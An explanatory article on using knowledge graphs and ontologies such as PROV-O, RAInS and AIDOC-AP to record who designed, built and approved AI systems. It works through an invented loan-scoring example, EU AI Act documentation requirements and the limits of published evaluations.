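# Knowledge graphs for recording who built an AI system, what it is for and who may inspect the record

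## What accountability information is and how a knowledge graph stores it

A knowledge graph stores facts as linked statements about people, things and events, in a shared vocabulary. The term spread after 2012, when Google adopted it for the linked facts behind the information panels in its search results. The underlying standards are older. *Trust, Accountability, and Autonomy in Knowledge Graph-based AI for Self-determination* (Ibáñez, Kirrane and colleagues, 2023) traces them to the Semantic Web, an effort that began around 2001 to publish data on the web in a form that programs can process and combine.

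Since 2021, researchers in computing, transport and law at three British universities have used knowledge graphs to record who designed an AI system, who built and approved its parts, and what its makers intended it for. Naja, Markovic and colleagues (2022) call the contents of these records accountability information in *Using Knowledge Graphs to Unlock Practical Collection, Integration, and Audit of AI Accountability Information*. They think it should cover every stage of a system's life and identify the individuals responsible for decisions and results at each stage.

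### Actors, forums and many hands

People use the word "accountability" loosely. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), wrote that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrow definition for judging the institutions of the European Union. Researchers who study algorithms have since adopted this definition, which treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist, can question the actor and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine, a minister's resignation or, for some officials, having to explain themselves in front of television cameras. Without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing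 information.

Account-giving usually has three stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum judges. A record of how an AI system came about is mainly useful in the first stage, but it also gives the forum material for its questions in the second. Publishing the record is not enough for accountability in Bovens's sense, because publication does not oblige any particular forum to examine the record or the actor to answer questions. For example, a bank could put the full history of its loan-scoring model on its website without having to explain it to anyone.

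Forums also differ in what they want to know. A court looks at legality, an auditor at money or efficiency, and a professional tribunal at workmanship. Bovens called this the problem of many eyes. For a loan-scoring model, a regulator might ask who checked it against lending law, while an engineer tracing a fault would ask which data went into it. The record keeper cannot foresee all of these questions, which is a reason to store the facts in a form that people can query in new ways later.

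*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) applies Bovens's model to algorithmic systems. It divides records into those *from* a system, such as logs of what it did with each input, and those *about* it, such as design documents, risk assessments and staff training manuals. Naja and colleagues' graphs cover design and implementation, so they hold records about systems. Finding out why a model refused a particular applicant will require the logs as well.

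A forum may also have trouble identifying the actor. Many people contribute to decisions in a large organisation, and they often leave before anyone can see how their ideas turned out. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, and Bovens described four ways forums cope with it. They can hold the organisation liable as a single body, let its head take the blame for everyone, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each person on their own contribution. Bovens thought individual judgement was morally far more adequate than blaming the head or an arbitrary member. It also requires the most detailed record, because a forum must know who did what to judge individuals fairly, but needs little more than a company's name to hold it liable.

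The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions, separate groups write separate modules, the finished program depends on other people's programs, and the hardware may also be at fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates the analysis for machine learning. One group frames the problem and picks the data, another chooses the type of model, a third trains many versions and keeps the one that scores best, and a fourth monitors the model in use. Developers also often start from a model that another company has already trained. Many people contributed to that model too, so the same problem recurs within it. If its makers never specified what it was for, they may share the blame when someone downstream misuses it.

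Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as "an addressable technical challenge", and work on accountability graphs depends on their being right. They are optimistic only about tracing; deciding who was at fault remains a moral or legal judgement.

Naja and colleagues start from the premise that machines should not count as legally responsible, so that people and organisations must answer for what AI systems do. They set three aims for the inspection of a system:

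- to make the processes at each stage of its life cycle transparent, from design through implementation and deployment to operation;
- to demonstrate compliance with laws and with softer rules such as standards and guidelines;
- to help investigators find the causes of a failure and the people responsible.

They illustrate the last aim with two people, Alice and Bob. If Bob faithfully builds a system from Alice's faulty design, Alice is responsible, or possibly both are. If Alice's design contained no errors, but Bob departed from it and the system makes unacceptable errors, Bob alone is responsible. A record can show who wrote the design and whether Bob departed from it, but experts would have to debate whether the design was sound. Holding Bob alone responsible also seems too quick, because somebody may have approved his version before it was released. This is one reason Naja and colleagues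 also want approvals recorded.

### Documents for human readers

Several groups proposed documents to record this information before anyone proposed graphs. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. A dataset's creators answer questions about its motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance, and name their team and the organisation behind it. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the datasheets, because they hoped that writing them would make people think about what they were doing. They also did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or versions.

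*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page record for each trained model. A model card lists the person or organisation that developed the model, its intended uses and users, and the uses outside its scope. It also reports test results separately for groups of people, for instance by age or skin type.

FactSheets cover a whole AI service as a customer uses it, which may combine models from several suppliers. In *FactSheets* (2018), Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM Research modelled them on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer gives written assurance that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet has sections on purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of the data, models and versions behind the service). Arnold and colleagues already saw that a service with bought-in parts needs information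 from the suppliers of those parts, and that somebody would have to track which organisation supplied which information.

Such documents are still standard advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no training dataset enter a registry without a datasheet. They are easy to write and anyone can read them, but it is hard to answer a question that spans many of them. Suppose a company keeps a hundred model cards and wants to know which models Bob built. One card has Bob's full name, another has his initials, and a third has "the credit risk team". A text search for his full name finds only the first. Naja and colleagues point out that software would struggle even to check whether a free-text report answers a critical question. The Model Card Toolkit, a program that helps developers produce model cards, stores the answers in JSON, a text format with labelled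 fields. The labels help a program find the right field, but according to Naja and colleagues, people still have to read the contents to interpret them.

This objection was stronger in 2022 than it is now, since a language model can extract a developer's name from a paragraph. But it cannot reliably recover an identity that the writer left ambiguous or an answer that nobody wrote down. Missing answers are common. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that people who publish datasets document the intended uses most fully, followed by the motivation, and say least about how they collected and processed the data. A datasheet's collection section should name the people who gathered the data. Changing the format will not make anyone supply those names, but it can make the gaps easier to find.

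### Statements that programs can follow

The Resource Description Framework (RDF) is the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for writing facts as triples, which are statements with a subject, a relation and an object. In the consortium's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026), the examples include one triple stating that Bob is interested in the Mona Lisa and another stating that the Mona Lisa was created by Leonardo da Vinci. Because the Mona Lisa is the object of the first triple and the subject of the second, a program can get from Bob to Leonardo even though no single triple connects them.

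Formally, a graph is a set of triples (*s*, *p*, *o*). The relation *p* is always an identifier. The subject *s* is an identifier or a placeholder for something unnamed, and the object *o* can be either of these or a plain value such as a date or a piece of text. RDF identifiers look like web addresses and are global, so two organisations that use the same identifier mean the same thing by it. Because graphs are sets, joining the vendor's graph *V* to the bank's graph *B* means taking the union *V* ∪ *B*, and anything with the same identifier in both becomes a single node.

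RDF itself does not define what most identifiers mean. Their meanings come from an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things and relations a graph may contain, for example that only an organisation can deploy a system. The standard ontology for provenance, the record of what produced something, is PROV-O. It has three core concepts. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a design document. An activity is a process that uses or generates entities, and an agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that can bear some responsibility for an activity. Naja and colleagues built their own ontologies on PROV-O.

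A named graph is a group of triples with its own identifier, so people can make statements about the group, such as who published it or under what licence. W3C's *RDF 1.2 TriG* describes a text format in which the writer puts the name before a pair of braces and the triples inside them. Many people use the name to mark where the triples came from, but W3C cautions that RDF has no standard way to signal this, so the parties must agree on it separately.

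SPARQL is the standard query language for RDF graphs. The user writes a pattern of triples with some parts left blank, and the software returns everything in the graph that matches. SHACL is the standard language for writing rules that RDF data must satisfy, such as "every model has a stated limitation". Checking software lists the entries that break these rules.

W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) treats asserting a triple as claiming that the relationship holds, and a graph of false claims can still be valid RDF. Version 1.2, still a candidate standard in April 2026, adds a way to place one triple inside another without asserting the inner one. A record can then state that Bob claims the model passed its bias test while leaving open whether it did.

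### A loan-scoring model in eleven triples

In this invented example, a vendor sells a model that scores loan applications, and a bank uses it. Alice designed the model and Bob built it, both as employees of the vendor. The vendor and the bank each keep their own named graph. Each short name in the table stands for a full identifier.

| Subject | Relation | Object | Named graph |
|---|---|---|---|
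| LoanScorer | is a | Model | VendorRecord |
| Designing | wasAssociatedWith | Alice | VendorRecord |
| LoanDesign | wasGeneratedBy | Designing | VendorRecord |
| Building | used | LoanDesign | VendorRecord |
| Building | wasAssociatedWith | Bob | VendorRecord |
| LoanScorer | wasGeneratedBy | Building | VendorRecord |
| Alice | actedOnBehalfOf | Vendor | VendorRecord |
| Bob | actedOnBehalfOf | Vendor | VendorRecord |
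| Vendor | supplies | LoanScorer | VendorRecord |
| LoanScorer | intendedUse | "Rank personal-loan applications for a loan officer to review" | VendorRecord |
| Bank | deploys | LoanScorer | BankRecord |

The relations *wasAssociatedWith*, *wasGeneratedBy*, *used* and *actedOnBehalfOf* come from PROV-O. The example also uses three made-up relations, *supplies*, *intendedUse* and *deploys*. LoanScorer and LoanDesign are entities, Designing and Building are activities, and Alice, Bob, Vendor and Bank are agents.

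Suppose a rejected applicant complains and an ombudsman investigates. The ombudsman's query starts at Bank and follows five triples, through LoanScorer, Building, LoanDesign and Designing, to Alice. No single row connects the bank with Alice. Another triple leads from Building to Bob. The bank's own record would not have been enough, since it has one row and does not name the vendor. The query works because the bank and the vendor used the same identifier for the model. Had the bank entered it as "CreditTool", the query would have stopped there without the software reporting an error.

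The example is also incomplete. The relation *used* records that Alice's design went into Bob's work, but not whether Bob followed it. There is no triple about approval, so nobody can tell from the graph alone whether the model was released without approval or someone approved it without recording it. A SHACL rule would flag the missing triple in both cases but could not distinguish between them. Naja and colleagues try to prevent such gaps by deciding in advance which steps people must document.

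The intended use is still free text. A program can fetch it for every model the vendor sells, but the graph doesn't help the program work out what "for a loan officer to review" requires of the bank. Naja and colleagues accept this, and also store the description of a model's limitations as ordinary text. Their graph attaches each piece of text to a labelled place, so a user can ask for the limitations alone and see who is responsible for them.

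### When a table or a file is enough

All eleven facts would fit into a relational database, with one table for people, one for activities, one for models and documents, and further tables for the links between them. A query in SQL, the usual language for such databases, can follow the chain from the model back to Alice. The database can also make the approval column compulsory, so that nobody can save a record without filling it in. A vendor that only wants to know which staff built which models should probably use a relational database, partly because it will already employ people who can run one.

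A database's identifiers may not work outside the organisation that assigned them. Bob may be number 17 in the vendor's staff table, but at the bank number 17 is someone else or nobody. If a regulator starts asking who checked the model for bias against older applicants, the database may also need a new column or table, while a graph needs only a new triple and, if necessary, a new term in the ontology. A careful designer can address both problems by putting global identifiers into the database and leaving room for new kinds of fact. Naja and colleagues compared their graph with datasheets, model cards and FactSheets but did not test it against a database holding the same information, so its advantage over a database rests on argument.

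A structured file, such as a model card in JSON, is simpler still. It is distributed with the model, and a developer can open it in any text editor and compare versions. This is enough for one model from one maker when readers will go through the whole file anyway. Files become harder to maintain when they repeat the same information. If forty models share a dataset and someone discovers that its collectors never obtained consent, someone has to correct forty files, unless the company creates a way for them to point to a single description of the dataset, which is already close to a graph. A team can begin with files and convert them later, because JSON-LD, one of the formats for writing RDF, is JSON with global identifiers.

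The main difficulty in using a graph is that the vendor and the bank have to agree on identifiers and a vocabulary. W3C notes that a vocabulary becomes more valuable as more people reuse it, so the first adopters have the least to gain. The effort makes most sense where several organisations each hold part of one system's history and an outsider may ask questions that none of them planned for. If the bank had built LoanScorer itself, with Alice and Bob as its own employees, the ombudsman could have found both of them just as quickly through a well-kept database.

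## Deciding which questions the record must answer

The ombudsman in the loan example could find out who designed and built LoanScorer but not who approved it, because nobody had decided in advance that the record should cover approvals. Ontology designers usually decide what a record should cover by writing competency questions, which are plain-language questions that the finished graph must be able to answer. "Who approved the model for release?" is specific enough to build from and test, while "The model must be accountable" is too vague for either. To answer the question, the graph needs terms for models, approvals and people, and relations that connect them. The designer can then write the question as a query, run it on a sample record and check whether it returns a name.

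Keet and Khan (2024), in *Discerning and Characterising Types of Competency Questions for Ontologies*, observe that developers have very little guidance on how to phrase these questions, which leads to ambiguous or unusable ones. In the loan example, Alice, Bob, the vendor and the bank could each be a correct answer to "Who is responsible for the model?" A designer who wants an answer that a court could use has to split this question into several.

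### 127 questions from guidelines, papers and use cases

Naja, Markovic and colleagues published a first set of questions, covering only the design of a system, in *A Semantic Framework to Support AI System Accountability and Audit* (2021). They drew on existing literature and on plans by the Scottish Breast Screening Programme, which was short of radiologists. The programme needed two radiologists to read each mammogram and was looking into replacing one of them with an image classifier.

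In 2022 Naja and colleagues extended the list to implementation, meaning the building and testing of a system. They collected questions from publications up to 2020 by regulators, professional bodies and researchers, and merged those that raised the same issue in different words. For example, Mitchell and colleagues' model cards record whether the developers had general or specific tasks in mind, and another guideline requires the goals, purposes and intended applications of a product. Naja and colleagues merged these into "What are the intended use cases of the ML model?" and added a term for intended use cases to the ontology. The merged question loses some detail, because a developer can list three uses without revealing whether the model is also meant for similar ones.

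The collected questions were mostly about technology, and often had no explicit link to the people behind it. Naja and colleagues therefore worked through three applications (autonomous vehicles, image classifiers for detecting cancer, and loan approval) to see what was missing. They added questions on seven matters:

- whether the people who built or evaluated a component followed its design, and if not, why they departed from it;
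- who performed each recorded action, and so answers for its result;
- which laws, standards and guidelines each component had to meet;
- who checked that it met them;
- who checked that it was fit for its intended use;
- who approved it;
- what guidelines the people deploying and operating the system should receive.

In their list of topics, Naja and colleagues credit part of the question about fitness for use to the European Commission's expert group on AI, so not all of this was new. But the additions shift the list towards named individuals and would fill two gaps in the loan example. Bob would have to log and justify any change he made to Alice's design, and someone's name would have to appear beside the approval.

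The final list has 127 questions under eight topics.

| Topic | Stage | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Design | Intended purpose and users, applicable laws and standards, who specified them |
| Datasets | Design and implementation | Composition, collection, preprocessing, suitable and unsuitable tasks, limitations, biases, who designed and produced them |
| Models | Design and implementation | Algorithm, decision threshold, excluded features, suitable and unsuitable tasks, limitations, biases, evaluation, who designed and built them |
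| Supporting infrastructure | Design and implementation | User interface and other software around the model, human oversight, audit and security mechanisms, explanations given to users |
| System evaluation | Design and implementation | How the system as a whole performs in tests, any tests by outsiders, who planned and ran the tests |
| Certification | Implementation | Certificates and who granted them |
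| Guidelines | Implementation | Instructions for installing, using and maintaining the system and for training users, who wrote them |
| Human decisions and approvals | Design and implementation | Who judged each part fit for purpose, who checked its legal compliance, who approved it |

Many questions apply twice, once to the design and once to the finished component. Suppose Alice expects LoanScorer to do badly on applicants with short credit histories, and Bob's tests show that it also does badly on the self-employed. The question "What are the limitations of the model?" then has two answers, and an investigator can see what Alice and Bob each knew. There are no questions about dates, because PROV-O already has terms for when an activity started and ended.

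### Comparison with datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

Naja and colleagues next examined how much of this information the three older formats capture. They set aside human decisions and approvals, which those formats were never meant to record, and used 96 questions on the other topics. For each question, two of the researchers marked whether a format captures all, some or none of the necessary information. They worked from the papers that introduced the formats and from published examples, including seven FactSheets. For their own approach, they checked whether the ontologies had the terms and relations to represent an answer.

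FactSheets come closest to the graph in coverage. Both cover the whole system, its supporting infrastructure, its evaluation, its certificates and the guidelines for operating it. Datasheets and model cards cover none of these, as expected of documents about a single dataset or model. Datasheets capture the most about datasets, followed by FactSheets and then model cards. Model cards and FactSheets both capture a lot about models and how developers evaluated them. None of the three has a place for the laws and standards that apply to the system as a whole.

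The comparison is too limited to support Naja and colleagues' conclusion that their approach "subsumes and extends" the other three. They had built their ontologies to answer these questions, so the ontologies were bound to do well. The comparison also did not cover anything after implementation. A FactSheet records when a service was first released, how often its makers retrain the models and how much performance changed with each update. In 2022 the graph had no terms for these facts, so each format could hold information that the other could not. *The RAInS Ontology*, the documentation of the group's vocabulary for AI systems, now includes terms for a system in operation.

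A "yes" for the graph also meant only that it had a place for the answer. No developers filled in those places as part of the comparison, and no auditors used the answers. A company could also add "Who approved this dataset?" to its datasheet template without adopting a graph. The comparison is decent evidence that the older formats omit useful questions, but weak evidence for storing the answers in a graph.

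The 2021 work came closer to a real test. Naja and colleagues wrote a sample record for a medical image classifier, with 19 design steps and 16 accountable people, and used their own audit tool to look up the answers. One set of answers showed that the team had mistakenly chosen a third-party training dataset that was unsuitable for production-ready systems. The record also named the people who had specified and approved the dataset. The researchers had written the record themselves, so it already contained the information needed to find the mistake. Still, the example shows why the intended uses of the dataset and the system are worth asking about separately, because the mismatch only appears when someone compares the two answers.

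### What lawyers and computing experts thought

Naja and colleagues also held two workshops, one with five legal experts and one with ten computing researchers and AI experts. They demonstrated and discussed the Accountability Fabric, their prototype software for planning, collecting and inspecting the records.

Both groups thought a standard structure would help regulators and investigators who need specific facts but know little about how AI systems work. They also thought it could give lawyers a common understanding of accountability in AI. The computing experts expected it to help newcomers organise their work and to make talking to customers easier. Participants could also imagine using the records to trace an error after deployment, when different people had worked on different stages.

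They found the list of questions comprehensive but wanted to be able to extend it if gaps turned up. They agreed that the record-keeping could become burdensome but expected that organisations could adopt it efficiently.

Fifteen experts are enough to notice an obvious gap in a list of questions. They are less useful for judging how much work the questions create, because a demonstration takes an afternoon and answering 127 questions about a real system could take much longer. Naja and colleagues left user studies of the records' practicality to future work.

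### 22 requirements from the EU AI Act

A company that sells AI systems in the European Union cannot choose its questions so freely. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation containing the information listed in Annex IV. The provider is the party that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. Scoring people's creditworthiness is among the Act's high-risk uses, so the vendor of LoanScorer would probably have to comply.

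In *AIDOC-AP*, Neumaier, Dam and Kovac (2026) turned this annex into 22 requirements and more than 50 competency questions. AIDOC-AP is an application profile, a vocabulary that combines terms from existing ones for a particular use. Each numbered item became one requirement, linked to the legal text, and an item with several obligations received several questions. For example, the general description of the system has three questions, about its intended purpose, the provider's name and the version. The item on architecture has four, about the algorithms, the components, how the components fit together and the computing resources.

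Anyone can check this list against the law line by line, whereas no official text determines whether Naja and colleagues' 127 questions are the right ones. The list will need updating, though. Harshvardhan Pandit, who reviewed the paper for the journal *Semantic Web*, pointed out that Article 11 of the Act, which requires the documentation, anticipates changes to Annex IV. Neumaier replied for the group that they could update the questions and then check the vocabulary against them again.

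The questions can also omit something the law requires. Annex IV requires test reports to be dated and signed by the people responsible. The four questions that Neumaier and colleagues publish for this item cover the validation procedures, the data, the metrics, and whether test logs and reports are available. A graph could answer all four without naming anyone who signed the reports. Naja and colleagues' list would fill this gap, because it includes who performed each evaluation.

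Neumaier and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphrasing is partly subjective and plan to have legal and compliance professionals review the questions. They deliberately favoured questions answerable from technical documents such as architecture diagrams and logs. This makes the list practical for engineers but leaves out some of the annex's legal and organisational content.

### A coverage score from language models

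Naja and colleagues checked by hand whether their ontologies could represent the answers. Neumaier and colleagues gave a similar job to language models. For each requirement, a model receives the text of the requirement, its competency questions, and a list of the vocabulary's terms with short descriptions. It selects at most ten terms that best capture the necessary information, assigns a score from 0 (no coverage) to 1 (excellent coverage), and explains its choice in three to five sentences. In symbols, the evaluator is a function

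*f*(*r*, *O*) = (*S*, *c*, *e*),

where *r* is the requirement, *O* the ontology, *S* the selected terms, *c* the score and *e* the explanation. When a requirement scores low, the researchers add terms and run the evaluation again.

They applied this to three versions of AIDOC-AP, using the models Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and GPT-OSS. The average score rose from 0.62 to 0.70 and then to 0.81. These are the five requirements that gained most:

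| Requirement | Core terms only | Architecture terms added | Data terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of conformity | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Data governance | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Technical documentation | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Record keeping | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Some of these scores are hard to explain by the changes to the vocabulary. The score for data governance jumped when the researchers added terms for software components and computing resources, then fell slightly when they added terms for data sheets, labelling and cleaning. The score for the declaration of conformity, the provider's formal statement that its system meets the Act's requirements, jumped by 0.35 when they added those data terms. The researchers may have added other terms at the same time, or the scores may be noisy.

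The models' averages also differed. For the first version, Gemma's average was 0.71 and GPT-OSS's was 0.48. This gap of 0.23 is larger than the average improvement of 0.19 over all three versions.

Neumaier and colleagues describe the score as a subjective estimate that nobody has validated against expert assessments, and warn against treating it as a guarantee of compliance. The journal's reviewers had further doubts, and the editor asked for a major revision. Two reviewers objected to the temperature setting, which controls how random the models' output is. The paper gives it as 1.0 "to ensure consistency", although a lower temperature would make the output less random. One of them also found that the public code for the coverage score did not explicitly set a temperature. The other was sceptical of how regularly the scores rose for all three models, and asked whether each evaluation had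 started afresh or had included the previous prompt.

The selected terms and the explanations are probably more useful than the score. If a model selects the term for logs to cover signed test reports, a person can see within a minute that the term doesn't include signatures. Neumaier and colleagues plan a more direct test, in which they will write every competency question as a query and run it on a completed record.

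### A record of an energy-forecasting system

Neumaier and colleagues completed one record, for a working system in CERTAIN, an EU-funded project on AI compliance. The system forecasts how much energy the members of an energy community will consume and generate. Its developers filled in an assessment form. An ontology engineer then spent about ten hours translating that form and a document describing the system's architecture into a graph by hand. The graph has 364 triples about 85 things, including 14 software components, five datasets and a change log.

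Ten hours is not much for a high-risk system, although it does not seem to include the time the developers spent on the form. The published excerpts are informative about the technology, showing, for example, that the developers combine meter readings with weather data and train the model daily on the combined data.

They are less informative about who is responsible for the system. Its provider appears as "Encom_Data_Scientist", which looks like a job title. An auditor who looked up the provider would find an entry of the right type but still not know which company or person to contact. The coverage score cannot detect such problems because it rates the vocabulary, not the entries. Neumaier and colleagues do not report how many of their competency questions the finished graph could answer.

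### What each list leaves out

AIDOC-AP excludes organisational processes, the steps of a conformity assessment, contractual and legal obligations, and monitoring after release. LoanScorer's vendor could use it to describe every component and dataset, but would need other terms to record how the company approved the model internally. Annex IV requires a description of the provider's system for monitoring performance after release, including the monitoring plan, so a provider may have to document a plan whose results the profile was not designed to hold. Such gaps are common. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) found that existing documentation templates do not fully cover the life cycle of an AI system while meeting the Act's requirements, and proposed new templates.

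Naja and colleagues' 127 questions include the approvals but end before deployment. They cover the instructions for installing and operating a system, but not whether anyone followed them. The list's sources date from 2020 or earlier, before companies commonly built products on other firms' large language models, so it has no topic for the prompts that steer such a model or the tools it may use. A company that rents its model may also be unable to answer many of the questions about training data.

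A vendor could combine the two lists, using AIDOC-AP's questions for the legal documentation and Naja and colleagues' for the people and approvals behind it. The ombudsman could then learn who approved LoanScorer and what the vendor had told the bank about using it, but not whether a loan officer had reviewed the rejected application.

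## Recording who designed, built and approved each part

The ombudsman can only get answers if people at the vendor write them down as they work. Naja and colleagues organise this record-keeping with two linked descriptions. An accountability plan, made in advance, lists the steps that people must document and what each step should produce. An accountability trace records what people did, when they did it, what resulted and who was responsible. Both consist of triples in the same knowledge graph, so a program can follow the link from an expected approval to the record of that approval, or find that the record is missing.

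### Plans, traces and the terms for them

PROV-O has a term for a plan but no detailed vocabulary for its contents. In *Semantic Modelling of Plans and Execution Traces for Enhancing Transparency*, Markovic, Garijo and colleagues noted that records of networked devices often lacked a detailed description of how the system should have behaved. Their ontology, EP-Plan, extends PROV-O with terms for steps, the inputs and outputs of each step, and the constraints a step must satisfy.

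The System Accountability Ontology (SAO) adapts EP-Plan to accountability records for any computer system. Its plans contain accountable actions, which are steps that somebody must document, and accountable results, which are the outputs expected from those steps. Its traces contain information realizations, which are the descriptions people wrote about the results. Naja and colleagues compare an information realization to a report and its information elements to the report's sections. An accountable agent is someone who can be held to account for an action.

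The RAInS ontology, named after the project Realising Accountable Intelligent Systems, adds terms for machine learning. With SAO alone, a query could fetch every section of Bob's report on LoanScorer but could not pick out the one on limitations, because nothing in the graph would mark it as being about limitations. RAInS has separate types for limitations, risks, intended uses and laws. It also has types for the main kinds of action, such as producing a specification, building a component, evaluating it and making a decision. The decisions include approving a part, confirming that it is fit for purpose and confirming that it complies with the law.

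In the next table, the vendor of LoanScorer has planned one step, training the model, and Bob has carried it out.

| Subject | Relation | Object | Part of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainModel | hasPermittedAgent | Bob | Plan |
| TrainModel | hasOutputVariable | ModelDescription | Plan |
| TrainingRun | wasAssociatedWith | Bob | Trace |
| TrainingRun | startedAtTime | 3 March, 09:00 | Trace |
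| BobsReport | wasGeneratedBy | TrainingRun | Trace |
| BobsReport | hadMember | WeakOnShortHistories | Trace |
| TrainingRun | correspondsToStep | TrainModel | Link |
| BobsReport | correspondsToVariable | ModelDescription | Link |

The last two rows link the trace to the plan. One plan can have several traces, which is useful because developers rarely get a model right the first time. EP-Plan's plans cannot contain loops, but if Bob dislikes the results and trains LoanScorer again, the second attempt can have its own trace.

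Naja and colleagues deliberately kept the plans coarse. A plan requires a description of the model without listing every section, so companies with different internal processes can use the same template. They hope that regulators and standards bodies will publish such templates with their rules. But Bob could satisfy a coarse plan with a single sentence. A company that wants more can attach constraints to the step, such as requiring the description to include a limitation, or break the step down into a smaller plan when several people write different parts.

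### Why the plan has to come first

Some evidence is lost unless somebody arranges to keep it. Naja and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose sensor readings will be available after a crash only if its makers designed it to save them.

Timing also matters for records of what people knew and intended. Suppose Alice expected LoanScorer to do badly on applicants with short credit histories. Her specification is good evidence of this if she wrote it before Bob ran his tests. If she wrote it after the complaint, she already knew how the model had performed and had a reason to remember her expectations differently.

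A plan also makes gaps in the record more informative. In the first loan example, the ombudsman could conclude very little from the missing approval. If the plan has an approval step and no recorded activity corresponds to it, the ombudsman knows that the vendor expected an approval and can ask what happened. Someone may still have approved the model without recording it, but the vendor can no longer claim that it never meant to keep such records.

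The plan can also specify who was supposed to act. If it allows only the head of credit risk to approve a model, and the trace shows that Bob approved his own, anyone who compares the two can see the mismatch.

This gives a lot of power to whoever writes the plan, because if the plan omits a step, nothing shows that its record is missing. An executive who set an impossible release date will not appear in the graph unless the plan includes a step for setting release dates. PROV-O treats a plan as an entity, so the graph can record who wrote it and when. It should record both, because a vendor that writes its plan after a complaint can fit it to whatever the trace contains.

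### The breast-screening graph

Naja and colleagues based their sample record of a medical image classifier on the Scottish breast-screening plans. The plan has 19 steps with one output each, and the trace has an activity and a report for every step of the plan, with 48 information elements in all.

The 48 elements include the 16 accountable agents, because SAO lets a report's content include people. For example, a specification might list who will be accountable for the finished model. That leaves 32 elements for everything else, fewer than two per report on average, so the record is thin by the standards of the 127 questions.

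In the published excerpt, one activity produces a specification for the CBIS-DDSM dataset, with a note that the data came from four American hospitals. Another activity uses this specification to confirm that the dataset is fit for purpose. An auditor can therefore trace the dataset to the people who specified it and then to those who checked it.

Naja and colleagues loaded the graph into an ontology editor and ran a reasoning program, which looks for contradictions and derives further links from the definitions. They checked the derived links by hand and found them all correct. The program also found a contradiction in ML Schema, an existing vocabulary from which they had borrowed some terms. ML Schema's definitions implied that nothing could be an experiment, but this did not affect the borrowed terms.

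These checks show that the vocabulary is consistent and can hold a record of this kind, but they are weak evidence of how record-keeping would go in a company. Because the researchers wrote both the plan and the trace, nobody forgot a step, left halfway through or disagreed about who had made a decision.

Naja and colleagues concluded only that the people who specified and approved the unsuitable training dataset in this record "could be potentially held to account". The rule they published the following year was less cautious.

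### Alice, Bob and the attribution rule

Naja and colleagues illustrate that rule with Alice and Bob. The rule relies on developers to log and justify every departure from a design. RAInS has terms for both planned and actual parts. If the specification calls for one dataset and the team uses another, the graph can list the first as an excluded object and the second as a realized object.

The rule depends on whether the design was sound and whether Bob followed it, and it covers two of the four possible combinations.

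| Alice's design | Bob's work | Who answers for unacceptable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Follows the design | Alice, possibly Bob as well |
| Sound | Departs from the design | Bob alone |
| Faulty | Departs from the design | The rule gives no answer |
| Sound | Follows the design | The rule gives no answer |

If Alice's design was faulty and Bob departed from it, he may have been trying to fix the fault. For example, the design might have used applicants' postcodes, and Bob might have removed them because they stood in for ethnicity. If the model then made a different kind of error, it would be strange to blame Bob as much as a developer who cut corners.

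Unforeseeable faults mostly fall in the last row. Suppose Alice's design was reasonable and Bob followed it, but a recession changes which borrowers default and LoanScorer starts turning down good applicants. Maybe nobody is to blame, or maybe somebody at the bank should have noticed, depending on who had the job of monitoring the model.

It is also hard to judge whether a machine learning design is sound. A specification can fix the data, the algorithm and the tests, but nobody knows exactly how the model will behave until Bob has trained it. Almost any bad result can make the design look faulty in hindsight. A fair investigator would have to ask what Alice could have known when she designed the model, which is another reason to keep her dated specification.

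Bob is to blame for the errors only if his logged departure from Alice's specification caused them. He may have changed the score at which LoanScorer recommends refusal, while the errors came from the training data Alice chose. Naja and colleagues describe their graphs as causal, but the links show only that one thing went into making another. To find out whether Bob's change mattered, an investigator could build the model to Alice's specification and run both versions on the rejected application. This works only if the vendor kept the data and code.

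A record of a shared decision can hide disagreement. If five people vote to release LoanScorer, PROV-O lets the record link all five to the decision and give each a role. But readers who see five names beside one approval can't tell that one of the five objected. The vendor could preserve the dissenting vote by instead splitting the decision into a smaller plan with one step per member.

Pressure from managers is harder to capture. Suppose Bob's manager tells him to skip the test for bias against older applicants because the bank expects the model the next day. Bob logs the departure and gives "lack of time" as the justification. Under the rule, Bob alone is responsible for the result. The manager appears in the record only if Bob names them, and the manager can probably read it. It would be better to require a senior person to approve each departure, with Bob's change log as an input to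 the approval step. The manager would then have to sign the approval, or the record would show that it was missing.

Much of the trouble comes from the word "accountable", which can mean that someone caused harm, held a role with a duty to prevent it, or is legally liable for it. Lawyers and philosophers distinguish these meanings, and each may apply to a different party. Bob may have introduced the error, the head of credit risk may have had the duty to catch it, and the vendor may have to pay, since in many legal systems employers are liable for harm their employees negligently cause at work. The EU AI Act also places its main duties on the provider, which in this case is the company, not Bob.

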